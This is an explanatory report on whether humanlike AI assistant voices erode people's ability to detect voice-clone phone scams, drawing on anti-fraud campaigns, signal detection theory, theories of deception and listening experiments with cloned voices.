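# Does deploying humanlike AI voices weaken the public's ability to spot impersonation?

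## Humanlike assistants, cloned voices and the warnings given to the public

Synthetic voices, which are generated by computer, have been used for decades in navigation devices and on automated customer-service lines, and until recently almost anyone could recognise one within a few words. Assistants and automated phone agents now speak with pauses, changes of pace and something like sympathy, and closely related software can copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. Criminals use these copies for voice phishing, a type of phone fraud in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim trusts, often a relative in trouble.

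Companies give their assistants warm, human-sounding voices, and each pleasant, harmless conversation gives users a little more reason to relax. Meanwhile, regulators, police forces and banks warn the same people not to trust a caller just because the voice is convincing. The question is whether humanlike assistants weaken the effect of these warnings, leaving people worse at spotting impersonators than they would be if assistants still sounded robotic.

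Humanlike assistants could also make the public better at spotting impersonation. People who talk to one every day have first-hand proof that software can sound like a person, which a leaflet can't give them. Or the assistants may have little effect, if people were already poor at telling voices apart.

In this section, a *generic AI voice* is a synthetic voice, such as an assistant's, that does not copy any particular person. A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice made to sound like a specific real person. A *humanlike voice* is a synthetic voice designed to be hard to tell from a person's, including in its warmth, hesitations and emotion.

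### How computers generate and copy voices

Early speech synthesis systems cut recordings of a speaker into small units, such as syllables or single sounds, and joined them into new sentences. Listeners could often hear the joins. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces what followed. In the 1990s engineers turned to statistical models of recorded speech, which gave call centres and navigation devices usable but inexpressive voices. In 2016 Google's WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound wave directly, reproduced much of the melody and rhythm (prosody) of natural speech. Later systems, including VALL-E in 2023, could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio.

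In a modern text-to-speech system, a linguistic front end converts written text into a sequence of speech sounds. An acoustic model trained on recordings of people talking then predicts the acoustic features of that sequence, such as where the pitch should rise and how the energy should spread across frequencies. A vocoder turns those features into a sound wave. The resulting voice may well be based on a hired actor's recordings, but it still counts as generic because the company does not present it as that actor and no customer takes it for someone they know.

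Cloning adds one component, a speaker encoder, which converts a short recording of the target into a list of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about the voice. The acoustic model uses this summary to generate the requested text as speech in that voice. A short recording is enough because nearly all the training has already been done on other people's speech. Voice conversion, a related technique, starts from speech instead of text. It keeps a live speaker's words and pitch pattern but substitutes the target's voice, so a fraudster can improvise in conversation while sounding like somebody else.

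Sources differ on how much audio is needed to clone a voice. Patti Adank and Han Wang compared cloned voices with human recordings in a 2026 study. The publisher's account of it, AIP's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), says a clone needs at least about 10 seconds of audio, while a voice like Siri's takes hours in a recording booth. *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), from the Australian research group ADM+S Centre, says publicly available apps need less than a minute. Campaigns usually give a more alarming figure. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*, a British bank's campaign page, and Age UK's *AI scams*, a charity's guide for older people, both say three seconds.

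Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, attributes the three-second figure to McAfee, a cybersecurity firm that sells protection against this kind of fraud. McAfee found that a three-second clip was enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the original speaker, but that score doesn't measure how many relatives would believe the call. The figure is roughly in line with the few seconds that Sun and colleagues report for research systems. The exact number hardly matters for the public, because one holiday video contains enough speech for any of these estimates.

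Companies that sell voice cloning also do little to prevent cloning without consent. Arshad reports a March 2025 assessment of six products by Consumer Reports, the American testing organisation. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users only had to tick a box confirming that they were legally entitled to copy it. Descript and Resemble AI, the remaining two companies, put some obstacles in the way of cloning without consent.

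Adank and Wang found cloned voices up to 20% more intelligible in noise than human ones, although they had expected the opposite. The result held for older listeners, for both American and British listeners, and for speech filtered to mimic a cochlear implant. The researchers do not yet know why. According to Sun and colleagues, clones are weaker at capturing individuality. Training keeps a model's average error small, which pushes its output towards the average speaker, so the speech can sound perfectly human while missing a particular person's habits. These systems also often have difficulty with regional accents. A mother might therefore, in principle, detect a clone of her daughter that would fool a stranger, but she would need to listen for her daughter's habits of speech rather than for a robotic voice.

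### Assistants and agents designed for warmth

The start-up Sesame has given perhaps the frankest explanation of why a company would want a machine to sound like a person. In February 2025 it released two demonstration voices, Maya and Miles, and said it was aiming for "voice presence", a quality meant to make spoken exchanges feel real. It argued that people tire of an assistant with a flat, neutral tone once the novelty has gone, so its engineers worked on emotional response, the timing of pauses and interruptions, and a consistent personality. In Sesame's own tests, evaluators who heard isolated clips had no clear preference between its speech and recordings of people, but they preferred the recordings when they were also given the preceding conversation.

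OpenAI gave a similar reason in August 2025, when it launched gpt-realtime, a speech model for businesses that build phone and voice agents. The company argued that a voice needs human intonation, emotion and pace for people to enjoy the conversation and continue it. Developers can instruct the model to speak empathetically, or briskly and professionally.

Amazon released Nova Sonic in April 2025, with call centres among its intended customers. The model adjusts its delivery to the caller's tone and can wait when the caller hesitates instead of interrupting. Two months later ElevenLabs introduced v3, a text-to-speech model that lets a scriptwriter mark where the voice should whisper, sigh or laugh. The same company also sells voice cloning, and its product was one of those Consumer Reports used to clone voices without a consent check.

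These are sellers' statements of purpose, and apart from Sesame's small test they are no evidence that customers mistake the product for a person. The stated purposes don't require that mistake, since people could enjoy a warm voice and keep talking to it while knowing it is a machine. But the companies pursued those purposes through breath, hesitation, laughter and timing, which might otherwise have helped listeners tell the machine from a person.

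Fraudsters can also use generic AI voices that talk well on the phone, without cloning anyone. *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives an example from Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice-security company Pindrop. His team had eavesdropped on a West African scam call centre for years when, in 2024, AI-generated voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 employees.

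### What the campaigns tell people to do

Official advice about cloned voices mixes three instructions: listen for flaws, distrust any voice, and verify the caller. Listening for flaws works only if the clone has flaws and the listener can hear them. Distrusting any voice takes no skill, but people still have to decide what to do about the caller. Verifying means checking the caller by something other than the voice, such as calling back on a known number, and it works equally well however good the copy is.

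The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued an alert on cloned voices in March 2023. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, published in December 2024, has the longest list of tips. INTERPOL's *Be Cyber Aware* gives the advice from a campaign that the international police organisation ran in the same month. Australia has national advice in Scamwatch's *How scammers use technology and AI*, and state advice such as Western Australia's *AI scams* (2024), from WA Consumer Protection. The table compares their wording with Starling's; a dash means the page has no instruction of that kind about voices or callers.

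| Source | Listen for flaws | Distrust any voice | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, March 2023 | – | "Don't trust the voice." | "Use a phone number you know is theirs." |
| FBI, December 2024 | "Listen closely to the tone and word choice" | – | "Create a secret word or phrase with your family"; hang up and call back |
| INTERPOL, December 2024 | – | "be cautious of requests, even from 'familiar' faces" | "verify identities through multiple channels" |
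| Starling Bank | "Tune in to any identifiable vocal tics or cues" | – | A "previously agreed phrase"; contact on another platform |
| Scamwatch | – | – | "call your friend or family member back on their real number" |
| WA Consumer Protection, August 2024 | "unusual speech patterns"; "a lack of emotion" | "Be wary of unexpected phone calls, even from people you know" | Call back; agree a "safe word" |

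Everyone in the table recommends verification, but they disagree on whether to recommend listening as well. The FBI's December 2024 notice recommends both, with the secret word and close attention to tone in the same list of tips. It doesn't rank them, so a reader who has no secret word yet might reasonably rely on listening instead.

The FBI has kept the listening tip since then, but its wording is odder. In notices of December 2025 and July 2026, it tells people to listen for the difference between a known contact and a clone, "as they can sound nearly identical", which is a good reason not to rely on listening. The July notice does not suggest a code word, but it is mainly about criminals who pose as FBI staff, and a family password would not help against them. *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, also advises attention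 to "vocal inflections, tone, and word choices". It refers readers to the FBI, so the two agencies should not count as independent support for the tip.

When the campaigns tell people to listen, they rarely separate comparing the caller with someone they know from checking whether the voice is a machine. Starling wants customers to compare the caller's speech with what they remember of a friend's, but only after the caller has failed to give the agreed phrase. The FBI's "word choice" can be read the same way, as when a daughter who never swears is suddenly swearing. Western Australia's "lack of emotion" is supposed to give away a machine. So is monotone delivery, the first sign listed in *Protect yourself from AI scams*, a customer page from the Australian bank Bank First. Those tips describe the synthetic voices of ten years ago. The ADM+S Centre makes this point about robotic tone, which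 it treats as a giveaway of earlier scams that realistic cloning has removed. Sesame, OpenAI and the others set out to give their voices emotion and varied delivery. A person who has learned that fakes sound flat could take a sob on the line as proof that the caller is real, and would then be worse off than someone who had never read the tip.

Distrust and verification do not have this problem, but specific advice on how to verify a caller can be flawed. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* suggests that people who are uncomfortable hanging up ask a question only the real relative could answer, such as "What kind of dog do you have?" The same page warns that scammers collect personal details from social media, and people often post about their dogs there. A phrase agreed in person is safer, and calling the relative on a known number is safer still, if the relative answers.

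The newer advice leans towards verification. In October, INTERPOL (2026) launched a campaign on AI deepfake scams, which use AI-generated imitations of real people. Its slogan is "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait," as reproduced in *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) by the face-recognition company behind CaraComp. The slogan doesn't mention how the voice sounds. In *AI voice cloning increases 'Hi Mum' scam risk*, the Northern Territory Government likewise advises only being cautious about urgent requests for money and calling the person on a known number.

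It is less clear how many people have absorbed these warnings. When Starling launched its campaign, it published survey results in *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024). In the survey, 46% of British adults did not know that such scams existed, 30% said they would know what to look out for, and 28% thought that a cloned-voice scam had targeted them in the past year. The last figure is doubtful because most respondents did not claim to know the signs. Starling also says on its campaign page that its own customers have not reported voice cloning as an issue. Experiments can test whether any kind of instruction improves people's ability to spot cloned voices.

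### Is it a machine, and is it who it claims to be?

Someone who answers the phone may have to judge two things about the voice. The *humanness judgement* is whether it belongs to a person or a machine, and the *identity judgement* is whether the speaker is who they claim to be. News stories about deepfakes tend to conflate the two, because the voice in the typical story is both machine-generated and an impersonation.

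Whether a voice is human and whether the caller is an impostor are separate questions. Suppose a bank's automated assistant calls a customer about a card payment and truthfully introduces itself as the bank's assistant. If she takes it for a member of staff, her mistake does her no harm, because the call really is from the bank. But if a skilled mimic calls a widow and pretends to be her grandson, she could lose her savings even though she correctly believes she is talking to a human.

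Whether a synthetic voice suggests impersonation depends on who the caller claims to be. It is strong evidence against a caller who claims to be a grandson, unless the grandson uses a speech device, but weak evidence against one who claims to be from a bank, since real banks also use synthetic voices. Voice conversion complicates this further because a living person chooses the words and timing while the listener hears synthetic sound, so the caller could fairly be described as either a human or a machine.

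Ron O'Brien, one of the victims AARP interviewed, had a half-hour phone interview for a job that turned out to be fictitious. By his account, he realised that the interviewer was a bot, searched its speech for mistakes, found none and went on with the process. Recognising the bot did not protect him from the scam. He grew suspicious later, because the job offer had come too fast.

Recognising voices also cannot help a victim who has never heard the real person. AARP cites a Microsoft analysis of scam reports to its helpline in 2025, with 20,400 cases of people posing as businesses or government agencies and 700 of people posing as family. The reports come from a single American helpline, and some relatives may have been too embarrassed to report. Even so, a ratio of about 29 to 1 suggests that most impostors do not need to clone a voice. Advice about a loved one's vocal tics does not apply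 when a caller claims to be from the tax office, because the listener does not know how that person should sound.

Listeners also perform differently when judging whose voice they hear and whether it is AI-generated. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% if half the voices were synthetic. Humanlike assistants could plausibly affect how people judge whether a voice is AI-generated, but it is much less obvious how they would affect people's memory of a relative's voice.

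### Measuring detection: sensitivity and criterion

A typical experiment on the humanness judgement plays people a mixture of human and synthetic clips and asks which is which. Percentages of correct answers are awkward to interpret, because they depend both on how well a listener hears the difference and on how ready the listener is to answer "synthetic". Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these with two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of synthetic clips that the listener calls synthetic. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of human clips that the listener wrongly calls synthetic. Then:

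d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the listener separates the two kinds of voice, regardless of any leaning toward one answer. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, measures that leaning. With hits defined as above, c is negative when the listener leans toward saying "synthetic" and positive when the listener leans toward "human".

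Take an invented listener who hears 100 synthetic clips and 100 human ones on four occasions.

| Invented situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| More trusting | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Less able to hear the difference | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.524), or 1.05. In the second, perhaps after a frightening campaign, she catches 85 of the fakes instead of 70, and the campaign's organisers might well call that a success. But she now also rejects half the real people. She has become more suspicious, but her d′ is the same to within rounding, and her total of correct answers has fallen from 140 to 135 out of 200.

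The last two rows show two ways humanlike assistants might do harm, which would need different remedies. A listener who has become more trusting misses half the fakes but still hears the difference as well as ever, so a timely warning could in principle restore her earlier performance. Warnings would help less if her d′ had fallen sharply. They can make her say "synthetic" more often, but she would then say it about her real grandson nearly as often as about the clone.

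The same calculation works for the identity judgement, with "this is not her" in place of "synthetic". Not all experimenters define a hit the same way, so the meaning of c's sign depends on the study's definition. If correctly recognised human voices count as hits, a positive c means a leaning towards "synthetic".

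## How deployment could weaken or strengthen detection

The spread of humanlike assistants could make a listener easier to cheat even if her d′ and c for telling people from machines stay the same. She may still hear that a voice is artificial but no longer have a good reason to treat that as a warning. Their spread could help voice phishing in other ways too, but it could also make phishing harder. Each argument has premises that could be false, and researchers could make observations that would count against it.

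### What an artificial voice is worth as a warning

*Cue validity* is how much a feature of a call, such as an artificial-sounding voice, changes the probability that the call is a scam. The argument from lost cue validity is that people treat an artificial voice as a bad sign, but stop heeding it once honest organisations start phoning with such voices and people notice that these calls are harmless.

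Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town receives 1,000 calls in a day. Twenty are scams with synthetic voices, and 10 of those sound artificial. The other 980 calls are honest, and 10 of them also sound artificial, perhaps because a clinic still uses an old reminder system. A resident who hears an artificial voice has a 50% chance of talking to a scammer. Later, honest firms replace some of their callers with AI agents, and the number of honest calls that sound artificial rises from 10 to 150. Now only 10 of the 160 artificial-sounding calls are scams, so the chance falls to about 6%, even though the scams are the same and residents recognize artificial voices as well as before.

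| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam calls that sound artificial | 10 | 10 |
| Honest calls that sound artificial | 10 | 150 |
| Chance of a scam if the voice sounds artificial | 50% | 6% |
| Chance of a scam if the voice sounds natural | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| d′ for separating scams from honest calls by this cue alone | 2.32 | 1.02 |

The last row applies the d′ formula to a resident who treats every artificial voice as a scam. Her hit rate stays at 0.5, but her false-alarm rate rises from 10 in 980 to 150 in 980. If she kept to her rule, she would now refuse 150 honest calls to stop 10 fraudulent ones, so she could reasonably drop it. A 6% chance of losing her savings still justifies calling back, but fewer people will do so at 6% than at 50%.

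The premise that people adjust in this way has some theoretical support. Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that people judging whether someone is lying combine evidence about the particular statement with general knowledge of the situation, and rely more on general knowledge when that evidence is weak. On this account, a listener who can learn little from the voice relies on her beliefs about calls of that kind, and most calls are honest. But Street was writing about lies between people, and he presented several of the theory's predictions as untested.

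In this calculation, the cue loses value because of agents that customers can still hear are machines. If the firms' new agents all passed for people, as humanlike voices are designed to, the number of honest calls that sound artificial would stay near 10 and the cue would keep its value. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* proposes putting a robotic distortion on all AI speech, which would increase the loss.

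The loss is also limited, because the 150 honest calls come from clinics, delivery firms and banks, not from relatives. When a mother hears an artificial voice say "Mum, it's me", the relevant comparison is with other calls from people who claim to be her daughter. Among those, an honest caller with an artificial voice remains very rare, however many firms use AI.

This could change if people's own assistants start phoning for them, which should soon be common, according to Schneier on Security. An assistant that says it is calling on the daughter's behalf, in a generic AI voice, would make it less strange to hear from her through a machine. An assistant that spoke in her own voice would weaken detection more, because a call in an artificial-sounding version of her voice might then be genuine. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) mentions that users already willingly provide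 recordings to build personalised voice agents.

This argument does not yet apply to calls in which an impostor poses as a family member, but those calls are not typical. In the helpline reports that AARP cites, far more impostors posed as businesses or government agencies than as family. An artificial voice is becoming less useful as a warning sign when callers claim to represent organisations.

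Researchers could test the argument by comparing people whose banks and clinics call them using AI agents that sound artificial with people who don't get such calls. The first group should be less wary of an artificial voice from an unfamiliar company, but equally wary of one claiming to be a relative. If both groups are equally wary of the company, people are not adjusting to the new odds that such a call is a scam.

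### Habituation, rarity and imitation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person meets repeatedly without consequence, as when someone who moves in beside a railway stops noticing the trains. It requires no reasoning about odds. It would apply to voices if an unfamiliar synthetic voice makes people slightly wary, each harmless exchange with an assistant reduces that wariness, and the reduction carries over to phone calls. People could then become less wary of synthetic callers even where no honest firm ever phones with a synthetic voice, which lost cue validity could not explain.

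Drawing on earlier work, Erscoi and Kinnunen write that beneficial uses of synthetic media, such as dubbing and personal voice assistants, have made its dangers seem less grave. Their own experiment did not test this. Text-message fraud offers a closer parallel. The review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that people who spend more time on social media are more vulnerable to fraudulent texts about social media. That association may have other causes, since heavy users also receive more genuine notifications, among which a fake one could go unnoticed.

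If voices follow the same pattern, the effect would be fairly specific. A customer who talks every week with her bank's AI agent might become less wary of callers who sound like that agent, but no more likely to believe a clone of her son. It is doubtful that habituation to an assistant carries over to other callers. Experiments can measure how a response fades within a session, but it is harder to measure whether months with an assistant change how someone responds to a phone call. A really good clone also doesn't sound odd, so there is no wariness for habituation to remove. If heavy users of assistants questioned a synthetic-sounding stranger as quickly as people who had never used one, that would count against the whole argument.

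The rarity of scams could also weaken detection by itself. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In the invented town, scams make up half of the artificial-sounding calls at first and one in sixteen later. Someone who answers many such calls and finds nearly all of them honest may start to need stronger evidence before judging one a scam. She would then miss scams with other obvious signs, such as a demand for payment in gift cards, as well as those that depend on the voice.

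The same effect should, however, make listeners more willing to call a voice synthetic, because synthetic voices as a whole are becoming more common. The rarity of scams can also influence people only once they learn how rare scams are, and someone who hangs up on a suspicious call often never finds out whether it was a scam. The argument fails if scam calls multiply as fast as honest AI calls, because scams would then be no rarer than before.

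People may also begin to sound like the machines, though this is more speculative. *Will AI shape the way we speak* (Székely, Miniota and Hejná, 2025) reviews experiments in which speakers adjusted their vocabulary, pitch and pace to match a machine during a conversation. It also cites a study that linked two features of London speech in Glasgow to viewers' engagement with the soap opera *EastEnders*. If people adopted the habits of AI voices, d′ for the humanness judgement could fall with no change in software or hearing. But they would have to pick up the specific features that listeners now use to tell the two apart, and Székely and her co-authors say it remains unclear whether the adjustments outlast the conversation. Recording the same people before and after a year of using a voice assistant would help test whether they do.

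### Genuine calls that break the rules

Scam warnings list signs of fraud, and they work best if honest organisations avoid those signs. Banks were sending emails with such signs long before voice cloning was cheap. For *Security and Usability* (2007), Mannan and van Oorschot opened accounts at six Canadian banks and compared the banks' security advice with what customers could realistically do. Scotiabank encouraged customers to join a mailing list that sent emails with clickable links and gave subscribers a chance to win $1,000 every month, but it did not explain how to check that an email was authentic. Mannan and van Oorschot pointed out that a fraudster could email customers to say they had won and needed to sign in.

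Troy Hunt's *This is your bank, please verify your details* describes the telephone version. Hunt, a security trainer, received a call from a withheld number. The caller stayed silent after he picked up, then asked him for personal details. Hunt offered to ring back on the number on the bank's website, but the operator offered to give him a number instead. He concluded the call was a scam and hung up. When he rang the bank's published number, he learned that the call had been genuine. He had complained to the same bank about the same kind of call a year earlier.

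His bank's behaviour contradicts the advice other banks give. South Shore Bank's *Phone Call Phishing Scams*, a customer page, says banks may need to verify personal information when a customer calls them, "but never the other way around". The American bankers' campaign "Banks Never Ask That" tells people to assume that any text asking for personal information is a scam, and that banks rarely if ever send links by text. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? was still asking banks in 2021 to take links and phone numbers out of their texts. Its *Is your bank protecting you from number spoofing scams* (2021) reports that Barclays and Danske Bank had already done so.

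Specialists also find some genuine messages hard to trust. *Real or Fake*, from the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes a bank's real fraud alert that linked to a domain the writer did not recognise as the bank's. The writer would have advised a less technical friend to delete the email and phone the bank. Zeltser's *How to Send Customer Emails That Don't Look Like Phishing* discusses account messages from Hilton, Mastercard and Delta, including a legitimate Hilton email with classic marks of phishing. Better practices by companies would not completely remove the resemblance between genuine and fraudulent messages, because criminals imitate whatever companies do. Nawrocki (2025), in *Why Fraud in Bank Communications Has Been So Hard to Shake*, argues that this imitation is why banks' old promise never to send anything that looks like a scam no longer works.

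People could respond to such contradictions by distrusting everything or by ignoring the warnings. There is more evidence for distrust. In a survey reported in Which?'s *Text scams epidemic laid bare*, seven in ten people did not trust texts from companies. *Mitigating Smishing* (Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum, 2024) found that 76.5% of participants judged simulated genuine texts to be fake. The review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* describes a "security expertise bias", in which people with more security awareness become so suspicious that they are worse at telling real texts from fraudulent ones. *Deceit and Deception*, a large study of phishing, found that a message can seem less authentic if it emphasizes security too much.

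Some of the apparent distrust may have other explanations. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined texts that people had sent to 7726, a number for reporting suspicious messages, and found that many were not fraudulent. Many of those were marketing, and some phones place "delete and report" right beside "delete", so a user may report a message without finding it suspicious. People also aren't over-suspicious in every setting. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants sorted simulated workplace emails, and in most themes they judged the legitimate ones more accurately than the phishing ones.

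None of these studies involved phone calls from AI agents. They show that people often reject genuine messages, but not that the contradictions make anyone more likely to believe a scam. A company could still repeat the old mistake by voice. Suppose a bank's AI agent rings a customer unexpectedly, speaks to her warmly and asks for her date of birth. She has read the FTC's advice not to trust the voice, so she hangs up, rings the bank and waits in a queue, then learns that the call was real. After the third time, she may stop ringing back to check. If customers who regularly receive such calls ring back as often as other customers do, the worry is unfounded. A bank can prevent the problem by having its agent request no details and suggest calling the number printed on the customer's card, as American Express does when Hunt asks to call back.

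### What people could learn from talking to machines

Someone who thinks machines still sound like machines will take any natural voice for a person's. Erscoi and Kinnunen suspect that many people believe AI is "not quite there yet". One conversation with a humanlike assistant should correct that belief. To suspect an impersonation, however, the user would also have to realize that software can sound like a particular person, such as their son, and an ordinary conversation with an assistant does nothing to suggest this.

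She also has to know that she is talking to software. A customer who mistakes a company's AI agent for a member of staff learns nothing about machines and gains another false reason to think that such voices belong to people. This protection therefore comes only from assistants that people recognise as software, however human they sound.

Listeners who do learn the lesson should become more willing to say "synthetic", which would lower c for the humanness judgement. This change can go too far. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) uses the term "scepticism shift" for a growing tendency to call genuine recordings fake. The argument would be weaker if people who use humanlike assistants were no more likely than others to consider that a relative's voice on the phone might be a copy.

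Practice could improve people's ability to hear the difference between real and synthetic voices. Erscoi and Kinnunen note, citing earlier research, that listeners often rely on outdated signs such as robotic delivery or abnormal pauses and breathing, which modern systems no longer reliably produce. Daily contact with a current assistant might give listeners more accurate expectations. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's own experiment, 47 participants marked the stretches of each recording that sounded artificial, and they did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Yet their ratings of the voices, on scales such as mechanical and expressive, differed between real and synthetic recordings. They seem to have heard a difference but been unable to use it to identify synthetic speech, which practice might teach them to do.

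Practice with an assistant helps against fraud, however, only if the assistant and the scammer's clone share audible flaws that remain after software updates. Everyday use is also poor training because users always know that their assistant is synthetic, so they never have to guess and find out whether they were right. If long-standing users are no better than new users at telling synthetic voices from real ones (measured by d′) when the voices come from systems they have never heard, they are not learning a general skill from ordinary use.

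The most useful lesson people could learn from humanlike AI voices would be that a voice doesn't prove who is speaking. Schneier on Security predicts that people will learn to distrust urgent requests for money from a familiar voice, just as they are learning not to trust images and videos. Someone who verifies callers as a result doesn't need to be able to tell a cloned voice from a real one. But people who know about fraud don't always check the caller. Krebs on Security (2020) describes a reader, "Mitch", who had worked in security for several years at a fairly large cloud service and lost more than $10,000 in a phone scam that lasted weeks. The article advises hanging up and calling back the organisation that the caller claims to represent, and warns that anything less leaves even knowledgeable people exposed. Using AI assistants may teach people about voice cloning, but that knowledge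 has no practical effect if they still don't call back.

### Why suspicion may not rise

The communication researcher Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory* would explain why such knowledge often goes unused. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them, and the possibility of deception does not occur to them until something triggers suspicion. Levine thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be impossible if everyone checked everything. However, it also means that a liar who raises no suspicion usually succeeds.

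Much of the support comes from experiments in which people sort true statements from lies. Levine explains in *When to believe lies* that their average accuracy is 54%, where chance is 50%, and that they believe more often than they doubt even when the experimenter has warned them. But asking people whether a statement is a lie already raises the possibility. For life outside the laboratory, Levine (2021) points in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* to the research assistants who pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting this deception is close to zero.

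*Hello, It's Me* (2021) tested a synthetic voice for one interviewer in live interviews, and none of the 14 participants showed any suspicion or hesitation. Only four said afterwards that something had seemed off. Several said that the presence of a real interviewer had made the fake one more believable.

If the theory holds for phone calls, months of talking to a humanlike assistant might teach people that software can copy a voice without making them any safer, because they would not think of it when a "grandson" rang in tears. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists warnings from third parties among the triggers of suspicion, alongside hidden goals and inconsistencies, so a campaign warning about scams could also trigger it. It is unclear whether a leaflet would still have that effect three months later. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better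 at spotting lies and worse at recognising truths, with the gains and losses averaging out. In signal detection terms, the response criterion (c) shifts while sensitivity (d′) barely changes.

The theory also weakens the case against assistants. If people hardly suspect callers to begin with, habituation has very little suspicion to erode.

Street objects that truth-default theory describes more than it predicts. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes someone suspicious can be counted as a trigger afterwards. He thinks people lean towards belief because honesty is common in their experience, and towards disbelief where they expect lies, as studies of police officers have found. Levine replies, in effect, that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. The balance may differ online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles,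 and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

An unexpected call about a parcel from an unknown number is much like the texts that seven in ten people in the Which? survey distrusted, while one from a crying relative is more like ordinary conversation. Street's account allows for distrust of the first and trust in the second, since people have different expectations of couriers and relatives. It also implies that publicity about cloned voices of relatives could eventually change what people expect from a relative's call. Truth-default theory gives less reason to expect that change, unless something in the call reminds the listener of the publicity.

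The two theories matter less for what people should do once they are suspicious. Levine argues that outside the laboratory people catch lies by checking facts, weighing motives and using what they already know, and rarely by judging the speaker's manner. This suggests that suspicious listeners would do better to verify who is speaking than to listen for flaws in the voice.

### What assistants add to cheap cloning

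Criminals would have voice-cloning tools even if every assistant still sounded robotic. Schneier on Security points out that people with the right know-how have been able to run cloned-voice scams for many years. Erscoi and Kinnunen attribute the growing ease of such attacks to open-access speech models and widely available recordings. To measure the effect of humanlike assistants, one therefore has to compare a world with them to a world without them, assuming good clones exist in both.

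Better voice clones make an artificial voice a weaker sign of a scam, even if honest firms change nothing. If scammers in the invented town improve their software so that only 2 of their 20 calls sound artificial instead of 10, while 10 honest calls still do, the chance that an artificial voice belongs to a scammer falls from 50% to 17% (2 in 12). If honest firms then increase their artificial-sounding calls to 150, the chance falls to 1.3% (2 in 152). That is lower than the 2% chance for a call picked at random, so an artificial voice is now slight evidence that a call is honest.

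Assistants may also have helped to supply the tools for impersonation. ElevenLabs sells expressive speech alongside voice cloning, and scam call centres can use generic AI voices without cloning anyone. Legitimate customers presumably paid for some of the progress that criminals now use, though no one knows how much later it would have come otherwise. Making assistants sound robotic today would not remove open models from circulation.

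Robotic assistants could also make humanlike clones harder to spot, because people who heard only mechanical voices from their phones and speakers would keep learning that machines sound mechanical. The case that humanlike assistants protect the public is strongest when they are compared with robotic ones, although news reports about cloning could also teach people that machines can sound human.

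Each prediction in the table assumes that only one route operates. A rise in c again means that listeners lean more towards answering "human" or, when judging whether a call is a scam, "honest".

| Route | Judgement | d′ | c | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cue validity | Scam or honest call | Falls | Rises as listeners drop the cue | Less, for callers who claim to be from organisations |
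| Habituation | Scam or honest call | No change | Rises | Less |
| Prevalence effect | Scam or honest call | No change | Rises | Less |
| Prevalence effect | Human or machine | No change | Falls | No direct effect |
| Genuine calls that resemble scams | Scam or honest call | Falls | Falls if people distrust everything; rises if they ignore warnings | More or less, in step with c |
| People adopt AI speech habits | Human or machine | Falls | No clear prediction | No direct effect |
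| Learning that machines can sound human | Human or machine | No change | Falls | More, if the knowledge comes to mind |
| Practice with synthetic speech | Human or machine | Rises | No clear prediction | No direct effect |
| Voice no longer counts as proof | Is it really her? | No change | No change needed | More |
| Truth default persists | All, when nothing prompts suspicion | No change | No change | No change |

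## Listening tests of cloned voices

The 80% and 60% figures that Sun and colleagues quote for cloned voices come from a University of California, Berkeley experiment reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024). The researchers asked one group of listeners to identify the speaker and another to judge whether the voice was real. The earlier studies they review covered only the second task.

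The voices belonged to 220 people in the United States, who had recorded themselves reading sentences aloud and answering open questions. The researchers cloned each voice from only two recordings, using the instant cloning service of ElevenLabs, whose software produced a robocall imitating President Biden in January 2024. Each clone then spoke the words of that speaker's other recordings, so every real clip had a synthetic version. The clips averaged about five seconds.

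For the identity judgement, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips came from one real speaker, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone. When the clips came from two real people whom software had matched for their similar voices, the median was only 11%, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything.

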